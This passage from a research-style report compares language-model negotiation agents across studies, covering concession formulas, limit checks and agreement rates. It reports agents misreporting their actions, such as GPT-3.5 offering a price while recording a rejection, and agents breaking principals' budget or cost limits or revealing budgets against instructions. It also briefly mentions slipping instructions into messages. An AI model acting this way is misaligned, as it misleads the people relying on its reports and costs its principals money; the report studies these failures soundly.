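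The model now writes a message and its accompanying data, and the two may not match. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, an agent replying to an offer lists only the terms it wants to change, and the program copies the rest from the other side's offer. The buyer's agent can therefore write just "$107" and keep the seller's fast delivery and short warranty. If the program instead copied the missing terms from the buyer's own previous offer, the same reply would bring back the 24-month warranty. This would reduce the seller's gain from $12 to $3, and the message would not mention the change.

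The monitor negotiation contains the opposite mistake. GPT-3.5 told the buyer "I can offer it to you for $400" but recorded its action as a plain rejection, so a program reading only the data would miss the offer. An agent can also accept and counter in one message, for example by agreeing to $112 and asking for $107. The program should return that message and request a single action rather than guess which one the agent meant.

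Before sending a counterproposal, the program can check its format and compare it with the agent's limit and earlier concessions, much as the checker in Albayaydh and Zhao's experiment did for its own rules. If the model meant to bid $107 but wrote $170, the limit check would catch the error, because the buyer's limit for fast delivery is $122. It would not catch a mistaken bid of $117, so the program also needs a rule that forbids the buyer from bidding more than the seller has just asked for the same package.

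### How much to concede

Long before language models, researchers had formulas for deciding how quickly an agent should lower its demands. The classic one comes from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*. Their setting was British Telecom's process for quoting the price of a customer's network, in which agents for different departments and outside firms negotiated over services such as credit checks and site surveys. An agent using the formula starts with an ambitious demand and moves towards its limit as the deadline approaches. Written in terms of the agent's gain, the rule is

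target = floor + (start − floor) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/b)).

Here *start* is the gain the agent first asks for, *floor* is the least it will settle for, *t* is the time elapsed, *T* is the deadline, and *b* controls the shape of the curve. Suppose the buyer's agent starts at $20 with a floor of $5, and 4 of its 10 turns have passed when it considers the seller's $112 offer.

| b | (4/10)^(1/b) | Target gain | Highest whole-dollar bid for fast delivery |
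|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | $17.60 | $104 |
| 1 | 0.40 | $14.00 | $108 |
| 2 | 0.63 | about $10.50 | $111 |

Faratin and colleagues call an agent Boulware if *b* is below 1, which makes it give up little until the deadline is near, and a Conceder if *b* is above 1, which makes it give up most of its ground early. The agent accepts an offer that is worth more to it than the counterproposal it was about to send. The seller's offer is worth $10 to the buyer, so all three versions send a counterproposal, though the last one comes close to accepting.

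In the original model, the formula sets each term separately and moves it from the agent's favourite value towards its worst acceptable one. The version above sets a target for the whole contract, following Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026). *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* uses this version as a baseline for language models. The baseline agent accepts any offer that meets the target and otherwise proposes a contract worth slightly more than the target. A whole-contract target suits the parts order better, because an agent that shifts every term a little at a time may never discover that dropping the warranty altogether helps both sides.

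Besides tactics that respond to the clock, Faratin and colleagues gave their agents tactics that imitate the other side's concessions and tactics that depend on a resource, such as the number of other agents still interested. An agent can mix them, for instance by giving the clock three quarters of the weight and imitation one quarter, then shifting the weights as time runs out.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes an agent that acts for a freight broker, who wants to pay a carrier as little as possible. The agent sets *b* to 3 divided by the percentage gap between the lowest rate and the target rate, so it concedes quickly when the gap is small, to make sure the broker gets a truck, and holds out when the gap is large.

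This can make the broker lower its bid when market prices rise during a negotiation, even though it can afford to pay more. Suppose the lowest rate is $1,800, the target is $1,836 and there are 10 rounds. The gap is 2%, so *b* is 1.5 and the fourth bid is about $1,820. Diesel prices then jump and the target rises to $2,000. The gap is now 11%, *b* drops to 0.27, and the formula gives a fifth bid of about $1,815. The carrier would probably take the lower bid as bad faith. Nguyen and colleagues fix this by finding the point on the new curve that matches the last bid, rounding up to a whole round and continuing from there. The fifth bid is then about $1,830. They prove that with this change the broker never takes back an offer, however often the target moves.

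### Should the model or a formula set the price?

A developer can let the model decide everything, use a formula to set the offer and have the model word it, or let the model propose an offer and have code enforce the limit.

The oldest of these approaches uses a formula to set the price. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* tried it in 2018, before chatbots could bargain unaided. A set of rules first reduced each message to a label, so that "How about 150?" became a proposal with a price of 150. A small model trained on human dialogues then chose the type of move to make next, such as a counterproposal. A rule set the price by splitting the difference between the two sides' latest figures. The code rejected any offer past the agent's limit and accepted all others. A final component picked a suitable sentence from the human dialogues.

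Online workers then bargained with this system and with others. It reached agreement 75% of the time, as often as a network that wrote its messages word by word, but it got much better prices. On a scale where 1 is the agent's target price and 0 is halfway between the listing price and the buyer's target, it averaged 0.23, against −0.32 for the network. The workers also rated its behaviour as more human, at 3.6 out of 5 against 3.0. Another version, which practised getting the best price it could, learned not to make concessions. It averaged 1.00 in the deals it made, but reached agreement only 22% of the time.

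Xia and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in OG-Narrator. They had found that models playing the buyer opened far too high, at 81% to 100% of their budgets. OG-Narrator uses a formula to set the bids, which start at half the budget and rise linearly to the full budget by the last turn. The buyer accepts if the seller's price is at or below the formula's next bid. The language model only writes the sentence that goes with the bid.

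The abstract reports that this raised the buyer's deal rate from 26.67% to 88.88%. Those figures match only one of the seven models tested, Yi-34B-Chat, and they use different denominators. The first is 248 deals out of all 930 negotiations, including those that ended in a format error, while the second is 799 deals out of the 899 negotiations that ended properly. With a consistent denominator, the increase is still about as large as reported, from 26.7% to 85.9% of all negotiations, or from 32.6% to 88.9% of those that ended properly.

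It is less clear what this result means, because the seller often lost money. With the formula, Yi-34B-Chat also made deals in 33 of 44 no-deal cases, up from 5 of 39 without it. The formula never bids above the buyer's budget, which in those cases was below the seller's cost, so GPT-3.5, which played every seller, was selling at a loss. Even where a deal could have benefited both sides, the buyer's average gain was almost twice the entire surplus, which is possible only if the seller often sold below cost. The first bid was 40% of the highest recorded price, while the seller's cost averaged 51% of it, so a careful seller would have turned down most opening bids. Xia and colleagues also conclude that the GPT-3.5 seller was vulnerable. In the parts order, the formula's bid for fast delivery after 4 of 10 turns would be about $85, and a seller who knew that its cost was $95 would refuse.

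Part of the improvement came from having a formula choose the actions instead of the model. Phi-2, a small model built for coding, properly finished 47 of the 930 negotiations by itself and 890 with the formula. This result is hard to reconcile with the view in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) that the base model's strategic ability limits the gains from prompting and modular designs. That view is probably right when the model makes the decisions, but when a formula makes them, the gains are limited by the quality of the formula.

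Later systems also kept pricing separate from writing. In *FishBargain* (2025), an agent for sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, one component chooses the move and another draws a price at random from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's limit. A language model then writes the reply. In the freight study, Nguyen and colleagues found that their formula achieved agreement rates and savings similar to those of GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model that set its own prices. The formula costs almost nothing to run, and an auditor can check how it produced each price. A carrier also can't get a higher rate from the formula by slipping an instruction into a message.

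Simple formulas do worse than stronger models. Zhang and colleagues tested three agents that conceded a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. The best of them captured 39% of the surplus. GPT-4o-mini captured only 19%, but the other twelve language models captured between 52% and 69%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The formulas were crude, and oddly the one that conceded fastest did best, so a better formula might narrow the gap. But OG-Narrator did better than models from 2023, which is no reason to expect that a linear formula would help a model released in 2026.

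Formulas are also easier to use when price is the only term. When an order has several terms, the formula also has to select a combination of them, which requires an estimate of what the other side wants. Formulas can still be useful for complicated contracts, since Sajja and colleagues found that their concession formula beat language models in one setting with very uncertain supplies.

A strong model that makes every negotiating decision itself can still improve with better instructions. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrite the strategy advice in GPT-5's prompt after seeing how its negotiations went. The final version included something close to a concession rule, written in words: open about a fifth of the way in from the favourable end of the price range, concede in shrinking steps, and never give up more than 30% of the gap at once. GPT-5's average score rose from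 0.67 to 0.78. The score is its share of the surplus when a deal is feasible, and 1 if it walks away when no deal is feasible. Its deal rate fell by about 7 percentage points, but it captured a larger share of the surplus in the deals it closed.

It is probably best to let a capable model propose the offer and have code enforce the limit. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows how this works for an agent that sets prices and advertising budgets but doesn't negotiate. GPT-4o proposes an action, and a separate program corrects anything outside the permitted range. If the model proposes raising a price by 60%, the program cuts the increase to the maximum of 50% and returns a warning. In scenarios meant to provoke mistakes, agents without this program broke the rules 82.7% of the time, and the agent with it never did.

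The program should return a bad offer to the model with an error message and let it try again, rather than correct the offer automatically. If the buyer's model bid $125 for fast delivery and the program cut the bid to the $122 limit, the seller could accept and the buyer would gain nothing.

How much a limit check helps depends on how often the model makes the errors it catches. In the price negotiations of Zhang and colleagues, seven of the thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never named a price outside the allowed range, broke their limit or took an invalid action. Grok 4.20 made such errors in 1.5% of negotiations and Qwen3.6-Plus in 2.1%. A 2% error rate is a serious problem for a firm that makes thousands of contracts, and the check costs almost nothing.

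The check should be ordinary code rather than a second language model. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), code decides when to accept an offer and when talks are deadlocked. In a test with five runs, the negotiating model met the requirements in its prompt but missed at least one that the prompt left out. A second model, judging from the same prompt, approved four of the five results. Five runs are very few, but the second model clearly failed because its prompt left out the same requirements.

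Code can also miss bad terms, because it can only check them against the valuations that the principal supplies. If the buyer says fast delivery is worth $12 when it is really worth $2, a price of $115 passes the limit check but loses the buyer $3 a unit.

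## How often do agents reach agreement, and what does that rate leave out?

Agreement rates for language-model agents vary widely between tests. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 reached agreement with a copy of itself in only 19% of negotiations. Six months later, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni et al., 2024) reported a rate of about 92% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The two models were roughly comparable at the time, so most of the gap probably came from differences between the tests.

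In the test by Davidson and colleagues, two agents had ten rounds to settle one or two terms, such as the rent on a flat, and got nothing if they left any term open. Before each message, an agent wrote a private note listing what it would accept. A "soft" agreement meant that the two agents' notes matched, and a "hard" one meant that both agents had also used a set phrase to confirm the deal. GPT-4 reached soft agreement in 28% of negotiations and hard agreement in 19%. Claude 2's rate fell from 61% to 26%, and GPT-3.5's only from 46% to 40%, so of the three, Claude 2 had the highest soft rate and GPT-3.5 the highest hard rate. GPT-4 followed instructions better than the other models, but its negotiations lasted 9.6 rounds on average, so most of them must have run out of rounds.

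Deng and colleagues gave their agents an easier job, since the agents negotiated only a price and could keep haggling until one of them accepted or quit. On average, their prices differed from the midpoint of the bargaining range by about 9% of the range's width. The researchers had to state repeatedly in the prompts that the price limit was absolute, because agents in early trials tended to treat it as a target.

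Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 92% agreement rate is well above the maximum of about 74% that economic theory predicts for rational bargainers in a related setting. An agent that bluffs less reaches more deals, possibly at its principal's expense, so the higher rate doesn't make Gemini a better negotiator than a perfectly rational agent.

### A test with a known opponent

When two language models fail to agree, it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. In TERMS-Bench, the price-bargaining test described earlier, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing one side with a fixed program. The researchers know the program's limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), but the agent has to guess them. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but can't change them.

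Each of the 13 models played the same 1,800 episodes, with up to ten rounds to agree on a price. In a third of the episodes, the buyer's and seller's price limits overlapped. Another third used the same prices but put the opposing program under more time pressure, which a good agent could exploit. The rest were no-deal cases. The agent was the buyer in half the episodes and the seller in the rest, and it made the first offer half the time in each role.

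The program comes in six versions, each of which appears in 300 episodes per model:

| Opponent | How it bargains | What its words reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly according to its own limit, urgency and stance | Its stance |
| Taciturn | Like Candid | Nothing |
| Expressive | Reacts strongly to the agent's recent moves | Its stance |
| Strategic | Like Expressive | Nothing |
| Stochastic | Reacts moderately, with a lot of random noise in its prices | Its stance, unreliably |
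| Adversarial | Plays hardball and is aggressive 80% of the time | Constant pressure |

The program never accepts an offer past its own limit. It accepts any other offer with a probability that depends on the price, the time left and the agent's recent behaviour. For a neutral Candid opponent of medium urgency, facing an agent that repeats the same offer, the probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = 6f + 0.5 − 2(1 − √(k/K)).

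Here *f* is how far the offer beats the program's limit, as a fraction of the allowed price range, *k* is the current round and *K* is the last round. Suppose the program sells the fast-delivery package in the parts order, with a limit of $95 and allowed prices from $80 to $130. In round 4 of 10, it would have a 59% chance of accepting $100 and a 44% chance of accepting $95, which gains it nothing. A buyer that bid $95 in all ten rounds would get a deal 99.9% of the time.

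If the program doesn't accept, it moves its price towards its limit. The same seller would cover 26% of the remaining distance each time, apart from random noise, so an opening price of $120 would fall to $113.50 and then to about $108.70. If the buyer had been raising its bid by $10 a turn, the seller would cover only 16% of the distance, and its next price would be $116. An agent therefore benefits from waiting, and almost any agent that keeps making acceptable offers will get a deal.

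### High agreement rates, very different deals

The twelve models other than GPT-4o-mini reached agreement in 95.1% to 99.9% of the feasible episodes. (The paper's text puts the low end at 93.4%, but no model in its main table is below 95.1%.) As before, an agent's overall share of the surplus is its agreement rate times its average share per deal:

| Agent | Agreement rate | Share per deal | Share overall |
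|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Program conceding 10% | 94.5% | 30.7% | 29.0% |
| Program conceding 1% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% |

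Multiplying the agreement rate by the principal's share of the surplus gives 0.993 × 0.699 = 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.999 × 0.523 = 0.522 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Doubao has the highest agreement rate of any model, but if the surplus were the $27 from fast delivery, its average deal would be worth about $14 to its principal, compared with about $19 for Claude's. The program that concedes 30% at a time matches Doubao's agreement rate even though it negotiates poorly.

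GPT-4o-mini reaches a deal in 52.2% of negotiations and captures 36.3% of the surplus in those deals, or 18.9% overall (0.522 × 0.363). Its low deal rate and its poor terms reduce this result about equally. Matching Claude Opus 4.6 on either one alone would raise it to about 36%.

Zhang and colleagues also put the negotiations into a simulated business, where the agent buys goods and resells them. Over 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best fixed program earned $48,776, although they walked away equally often. Claude missed 29% of the available profit, the program 50% and GPT-4o-mini 80%. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the scenarios and still lost money on about a third of the deals it made. When the researchers linked a series of these purchases into one session and added running costs, the five strongest models survived every session. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in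 half of its sessions. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of its four, but four sessions are too few to say much about Grok.

The ranking of the models hardly changed when the researchers used real Amazon prices. In that version, the typical bargaining range covered only 1.3% of the allowed prices, down from 25%, so an agent had to start from the product's usual price to have much chance of finding it. Claude Opus 4.6 still captured 71% of the surplus, but Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 60% to 49% and GPT-4o-mini from 19% to 9%. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on artificial prices, but weak evidence of how the models would do against people, because the opponent was the same program.

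### Why agents capture less than they could

Every model did worse when the opponent's words contained useful information. Candid and Taciturn opponents follow the same rules for prices and acceptance, as do Expressive and Strategic ones, so an agent that ignored the words should do about equally well against either opponent in a pair. But the models captured between 1 and 7 percentage points less of the surplus from the opponents whose words revealed their stance. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6 points. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly words lead agents to concede too much and that pressure makes them behave erratically. The loss was smaller with Amazon prices, perhaps because the product's usual price gave the agents a firmer reference point.

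The agents' guesses about the opponent are another possible weakness. They didn't improve over the ten rounds, and for some models they got worse. But better guesses may not help much, since Grok 4.20 guessed most accurately but got only average results. To find out what was holding the agents back, the researchers compared them with a reference policy, calculated by working backwards from the last round and meant to be the best possible way to play against this program. The policy isn't given the opponent's limit, but it is given the program's rules and always interprets the program's stated mood correctly. Judging by the published ratios, it captures about nine tenths of the surplus.

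They then gave the agent extra information in two steps. In the first, it received the correct probabilities at each round, including a best estimate of the opponent's limit, a 90% range for that limit and the odds of each stance. In the second, it received the true values. The table shows how much of the gap between the ordinary agent and the reference policy each step closes. Each row adds up to 100%.

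| Model | Correct probabilities | True values instead of probabilities | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini can't use the information; it plays badly even when it knows the opponent's limit, as the previous section described. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 play very well when they know the limit, but barely better than usual when they have only the correct probabilities. The reference policy doesn't know the limit either, yet it does much better with the same probabilities. The two stronger models therefore lack skill at making offers when they are unsure what the other side will accept.

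Part of the gap, though, comes from information the agents lack. The reference policy takes into account that this program will often accept a deal that gains it nothing, but an agent meeting the program for the first time has no evidence of that. A human seller might well refuse such an offer or leave, so an agent could fall short of the reference policy and still be bargaining sensibly by ordinary standards.

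The reference policy may also be crude. Claude Opus 4.7 beat it when given the true values, which is possible because it then had more information than the policy. But according to the paper, the policy's calculation considers possible limits only at intervals of 50, while the allowed price range in the main test is 100 wide. If those figures are on the same scale, the policy distinguishes only two or three possible limits. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

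### When there is no deal to make

False agreements were almost absent. Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal in the 600 no-deal cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one.

This is less impressive than it looks, because the program always respects its own limit. If the seller program needs $123 and the buyer's agent can pay at most $122, they can agree only if the agent breaks its own limit. An agent could misjudge the situation completely, keep bidding $122 until the rounds ran out, and still get a perfect score. The program may also end the talks itself, since it can walk away in the later rounds if the agent's offers are past the program's limit.

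A better measure is how often the agent itself recognises that no deal is possible and leaves. That rate ranged from 6% to 100% across the models. In a real purchase, an agent at the low end would waste time and could keep its principal from finding another supplier.

### When both sides are language models

*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) uses the more common design, in which language models play both sides. The original version, from February 2026, has 111 tasks, ranging from one buyer and one seller to markets with several of each. The agents negotiate the prices of products such as used cars, software and luxury watches for up to 20 rounds. In the main test, every agent in a task ran on the same model, and each model attempted each task once.

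| Model | Agreement rate | Timeouts | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3% | 20.7% | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4% | 48.6% | 15.0 |

The two small models often failed when they had almost agreed. In 25 of Llama's 54 failures, the buyer's and seller's proposed prices came within $5 of each other at some point, on products that cost at least $350. The rules may have caused some of these failures, because they recognise a deal only when both sides propose the same price. If an agent could have accepted the other side's offer, as in ordinary alternating-offers bargaining, some of these negotiations would probably have ended in deals.

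A perfect agreement rate also doesn't show how the agents divided the surplus. The scoring formula implies that GPT-5.2's sellers took roughly 70% of it and its buyers less than 30%. Both sides used the same model, so a principal using GPT-5.2 as a buyer would have done much worse than one using it as a seller, even though the agents reached agreement every time.

Liu and colleagues later rebuilt the test with 160 tasks in online shopping, taxi rides, food delivery and flat rentals. Each message must now contain a complete contract in JSON, with a price and other terms, and each side has private weights for what the terms are worth. Scores are on a scale where 1 is the most the two sides could gain together, and failed negotiations and deals that broke either side's limit count as zero. Of the five models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.54, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.43, GPT-5.4 0.41,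 Qwen3-VL-32B 0.35 and InternVL3-38B 0.29. GPT-5.4 timed out less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but still averaged slightly less. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is working out how to create value across several terms.

### What changes the rate without changing the agent

In a hypothetical example, two simple agents bargain over the fast-delivery package in the parts order. The seller opens at $125 and comes down $3 a round until it reaches its limit, while the buyer opens at $90 and goes up $3 a round. With the usual bargaining range of $95 to $122, they meet in round 7 at about $107. If the seller's basic cost rises by $20, the range shrinks to $115 to $122. The seller then stops at $115, and the buyer doesn't reach that price until round 10.

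In a test made up of these two negotiations, the same agents would have an agreement rate of 50% with a limit of eight rounds and 100% with a limit of ten.

Real agents have the same trouble with narrow ranges. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the seller's limit was $1,000 and the buyer's was $1,100. The seller opened at $2,000 and later turned down $1,050, hoping for more, before the two eventually agreed. In TERMS-Bench, the hardest episodes have narrower ranges, tougher opponents and more time pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 78% of the surplus in the easiest group and 45% in the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, fifth overall, came first in the hardest group with 51%, while GLM-5.1 fell from second to ninth. Someone choosing a model for tight negotiations should therefore look at the results for hard cases, because a different model leads on average.

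The number of rounds also matters for the TERMS-Bench program. By its acceptance formula, a buyer that always bids exactly the seller's limit would get a deal 62% of the time with one round, 90% with three, 97% with five and 99.9% with ten. GPT-4's 19% in 2024 would presumably have been higher with 20 rounds.

The opponent can matter even more. In AgenticPay's simplest task, with one buyer, one seller and one product, Llama 3.1 8B reached agreement 87.5% of the time across pairings that included stronger models. The rate was 51.4% when it played only against itself, though on a wider mix of tasks. An opponent that sells at a loss, like the GPT-3.5 seller in the previous section, raises the rate further, but a high rate reached that way is a bad sign.

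An agreement rate is meaningful only if researchers report cases where a deal is feasible separately from cases where it isn't. Combining them can make a good agent look unreliable. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 made a deal in 99.3% of the feasible episodes and in none of the others. Its agreement rate over all 1,800 episodes is 66.2%. A perfect agent would score 66.7%, while an agent that accepted anything would score 100%.

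For these reasons, the jump from 19% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2026 can't be read as a measure of progress. The fairest comparison is between models that faced the same opponent in the same episodes. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, reached a deal in 52% of the cases where one was possible, while every 2026 model did so in at least 95%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even then. But the newer models clearly have little trouble agreeing on a simple price. Their agreement rates are so close to 100% that this measure can no longer show whether the next generation negotiates better.

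## Do agents keep to their limits and walk away from bad deals?

An agent that breaks its limit can cost its principal money. In the parts order, the buyer's limit for fast delivery is $122, so an agent that pays $125 loses $3 a unit. The seller's cost is $95, so an agent that sells at $92 also loses $3 a unit.

An agent can also overpay within its limit. Suppose the seller lists fast delivery at $115, and the buyer's agent pays $118 because it is allowed to spend up to $122. The buyer gains $4 but would have gained $7 by paying the listed price. An agent may also keep haggling when it should leave. If the seller's basic cost rises to $118, no package is acceptable to both sides, and further rounds waste time and computing.

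### A test of nine models

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured all of these errors. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products (vehicles, electronics and homes), had GPT-4o estimate what each one cost the seller, and used 50 of them in the main experiment. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets. For a Toyota Camry, one of the 100 products, they work out like this:

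| Budget level | Rule | Camry |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120% of retail price | $32,394 |
| Retail | Retail price | $26,995 |
| Mid | Halfway between cost and retail price | $24,296 |
| Wholesale | Seller's cost | $21,596 |
| Low | 80% of seller's cost | $17,277 |

The prompts told the buyer never to exceed its budget and the seller never to sell below cost. At the lowest level, any deal breaks at least one of these limits, so the agents should walk away.

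The agents haggled in ordinary prose for up to 30 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o extracted the seller's price from the text and judged whether the buyer had accepted it. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, for a total of 20,250 negotiations, or 2,250 per model in each role. The table shows deals that broke a limit as a share of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal.

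| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The over-budget rates look better than they should because they include the two largest budgets, which no model exceeded. Across the other three budgets, the rates work out to 19.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 10.4% for GPT-3.5 and 3.6% for GPT-4.1. Most sellers sold below cost more often at the lowest budget than at any other, and Qwen2.5-7B did so there almost 18.5% of the time. o4-mini sold below cost only at that budget, in about 7 of 450 negotiations.

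Some of these breaches may be misreadings, since a language model had to find the price and the acceptance in the text. The free-text negotiation results in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* were wrong at first for a similar reason. Other breaches are clear, such as one described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025). A buyer had $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought it.

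Zhu and colleagues counted a deal as an overpayment if the price was above retail. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes overpaid when they had a large budget, and the other five did not. Typically, the seller asked for the buyer's budget, the buyer revealed it, and the seller raised its price to match. According to the paper, the prompt told buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. The instruction is in the shortened prompt in the main text but not in the full prompt in the appendix, so the agents may never have received it. They might have ignored it anyway, as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano often did in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), where they revealed their limits early as sellers despite instructions not to.

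Buyers with more money bargained less, even when they didn't overpay. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap is inevitable, because a buyer with $21,596 can't afford the Camry without a 20% discount.

A negotiation counted as deadlocked if it reached the 30-round limit with no deal and no refusal. This happened most with weaker buyers on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. They kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one.

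### What a weaker agent loses

An agent can stay within every limit and still cost its principal a lot of money. Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases in which DeepSeek-R1, their example of a strong agent, made deals with a copy of itself and with each of three weaker models. Against DeepSeek-R1, the weaker buyers paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as a buyer, and the weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less than it did as a seller.

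The percentages given for the sellers' losses are changes in price, although the paper calls them lost profit and Stanford HAI repeats this. The loss of profit is probably much larger. As the seller, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average discount of 6.11%, and GPT-3.5 gave 17.35%. With those discounts, DeepSeek-R1 would sell the Camry for $25,346 and make $3,750, while GPT-3.5 would sell it for $22,311 and make $715, which is 81% less profit from a price 12% lower.

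The choice of seller also affected the discount more than the choice of buyer did. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across sellers. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points across buyers.

### What a small error rate costs

Suppose two sellers' agents each make 1,000 contracts for fast delivery, each for 100 units. The first always sells at $108, gaining $13 a unit, for a total of $1.3 million. The second sells at the same price except in 2% of its contracts, where it sells at $85, which is $10 below cost. Those 20 contracts lose $20,000 instead of earning $26,000, so the errors cost $46,000.

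If the second agent gets $109 on its other 980 contracts, the extra dollar brings in $98,000. It finishes $52,000 ahead of the careful agent, despite selling below cost 20 times.

In general, if a share *p* of contracts are bad, each loses *L* per unit, and a normal contract gains *g*, the agent breaks even with a price increase on its other contracts of

p(g + L) / (1 − p).

| Share of bad contracts | Loss per unit | Total cost of errors | Price increase needed |
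|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $10 | $11,500 | $0.12 |
| 2% | $10 | $46,000 | $0.47 |
| 8% | $10 | $184,000 | $2.00 |
| 2% | $50 | $126,000 | $1.29 |

A 2% error rate is tolerable if the agent is otherwise a better negotiator and its errors are small, but much less so if they are large. An agent that typed $10.80 instead of $108 would lose $8,420 on a single contract, more than the total loss from eight ordinary bad contracts.

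The calculation also assumes that the error rate is the same against every opponent. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* gives a reason to doubt this. It tested five models from 2025, with 200 no-deal cases for each pairing. GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 2.3% of these cases on average, but in 11.5% when the buyer was o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5% of cases against o3, and o3 never did against itself. Anyone who discovers that a firm's agent gives in under pressure can use the same tactics on every contract the agent negotiates with them.

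### How far newer models have improved

The newest models that Zhu and colleagues tested date from spring 2025. Later ones seem much more reliable. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared older and newer models negotiating the same kind of supply contract. One side accepted an expected loss in 19.2% of the older group's contracts and in none of those negotiated by the flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. This is better evidence of progress than a comparison between different tests, and it is consistent with the near-absence of false agreements in TERMS-Bench.

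How often agents break their limits also depends on the setup. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, o3 went over budget in 2.73% of negotiations. In the no-deal cases of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, o3 broke its limit as a buyer only 0.10% of the time. Agents in that second study made and accepted offers through structured commands, and the prompt required them to calculate their gain before accepting. Either difference could have helped, and the structured commands also left less room for misreadings.

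### Why agents accept bad deals

One common explanation is that training makes language models too agreeable. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* gives agreeableness as the cause but doesn't test this, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* presents it only as a possible cause.

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, came closer to testing this. They had models bargain over consumer products and used prompts to vary the agents' personalities, with 100 negotiations per condition. An agreeable personality raised the agreement rate from 37% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 31% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4. A disagreeable personality cut it to 1% for GPT-4o and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The disagreeable GPT-4o agents still moved from their opening offers in 90% of negotiations, so they were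 bargaining but rarely accepted a deal.

Keluskar and colleagues found that agreeableness affects acceptance, but they counted all acceptances together, so their result doesn't show that agreeable agents accept bad deals. A prompt that describes an agent as kind may also have different effects from months of training.

Other evidence suggests that a model can be cooperative and still refuse a loss. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives voting on a plan that needed unanimous approval. In all 83 cases where one group would have lost points under the plan, that group's representative voted no. All three voted yes on the 37 plans that helped everyone. These agents voted on a single offer, though, and didn't have to keep refusing through rounds of haggling.

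Zhang and colleagues likewise found that keeping to a limit was separate from bargaining style. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible but sometimes broke its limit when none was, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly but kept to its limit. If agreeableness were the main cause of breaches, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro would be expected to break its limit more often than GLM-5.1.

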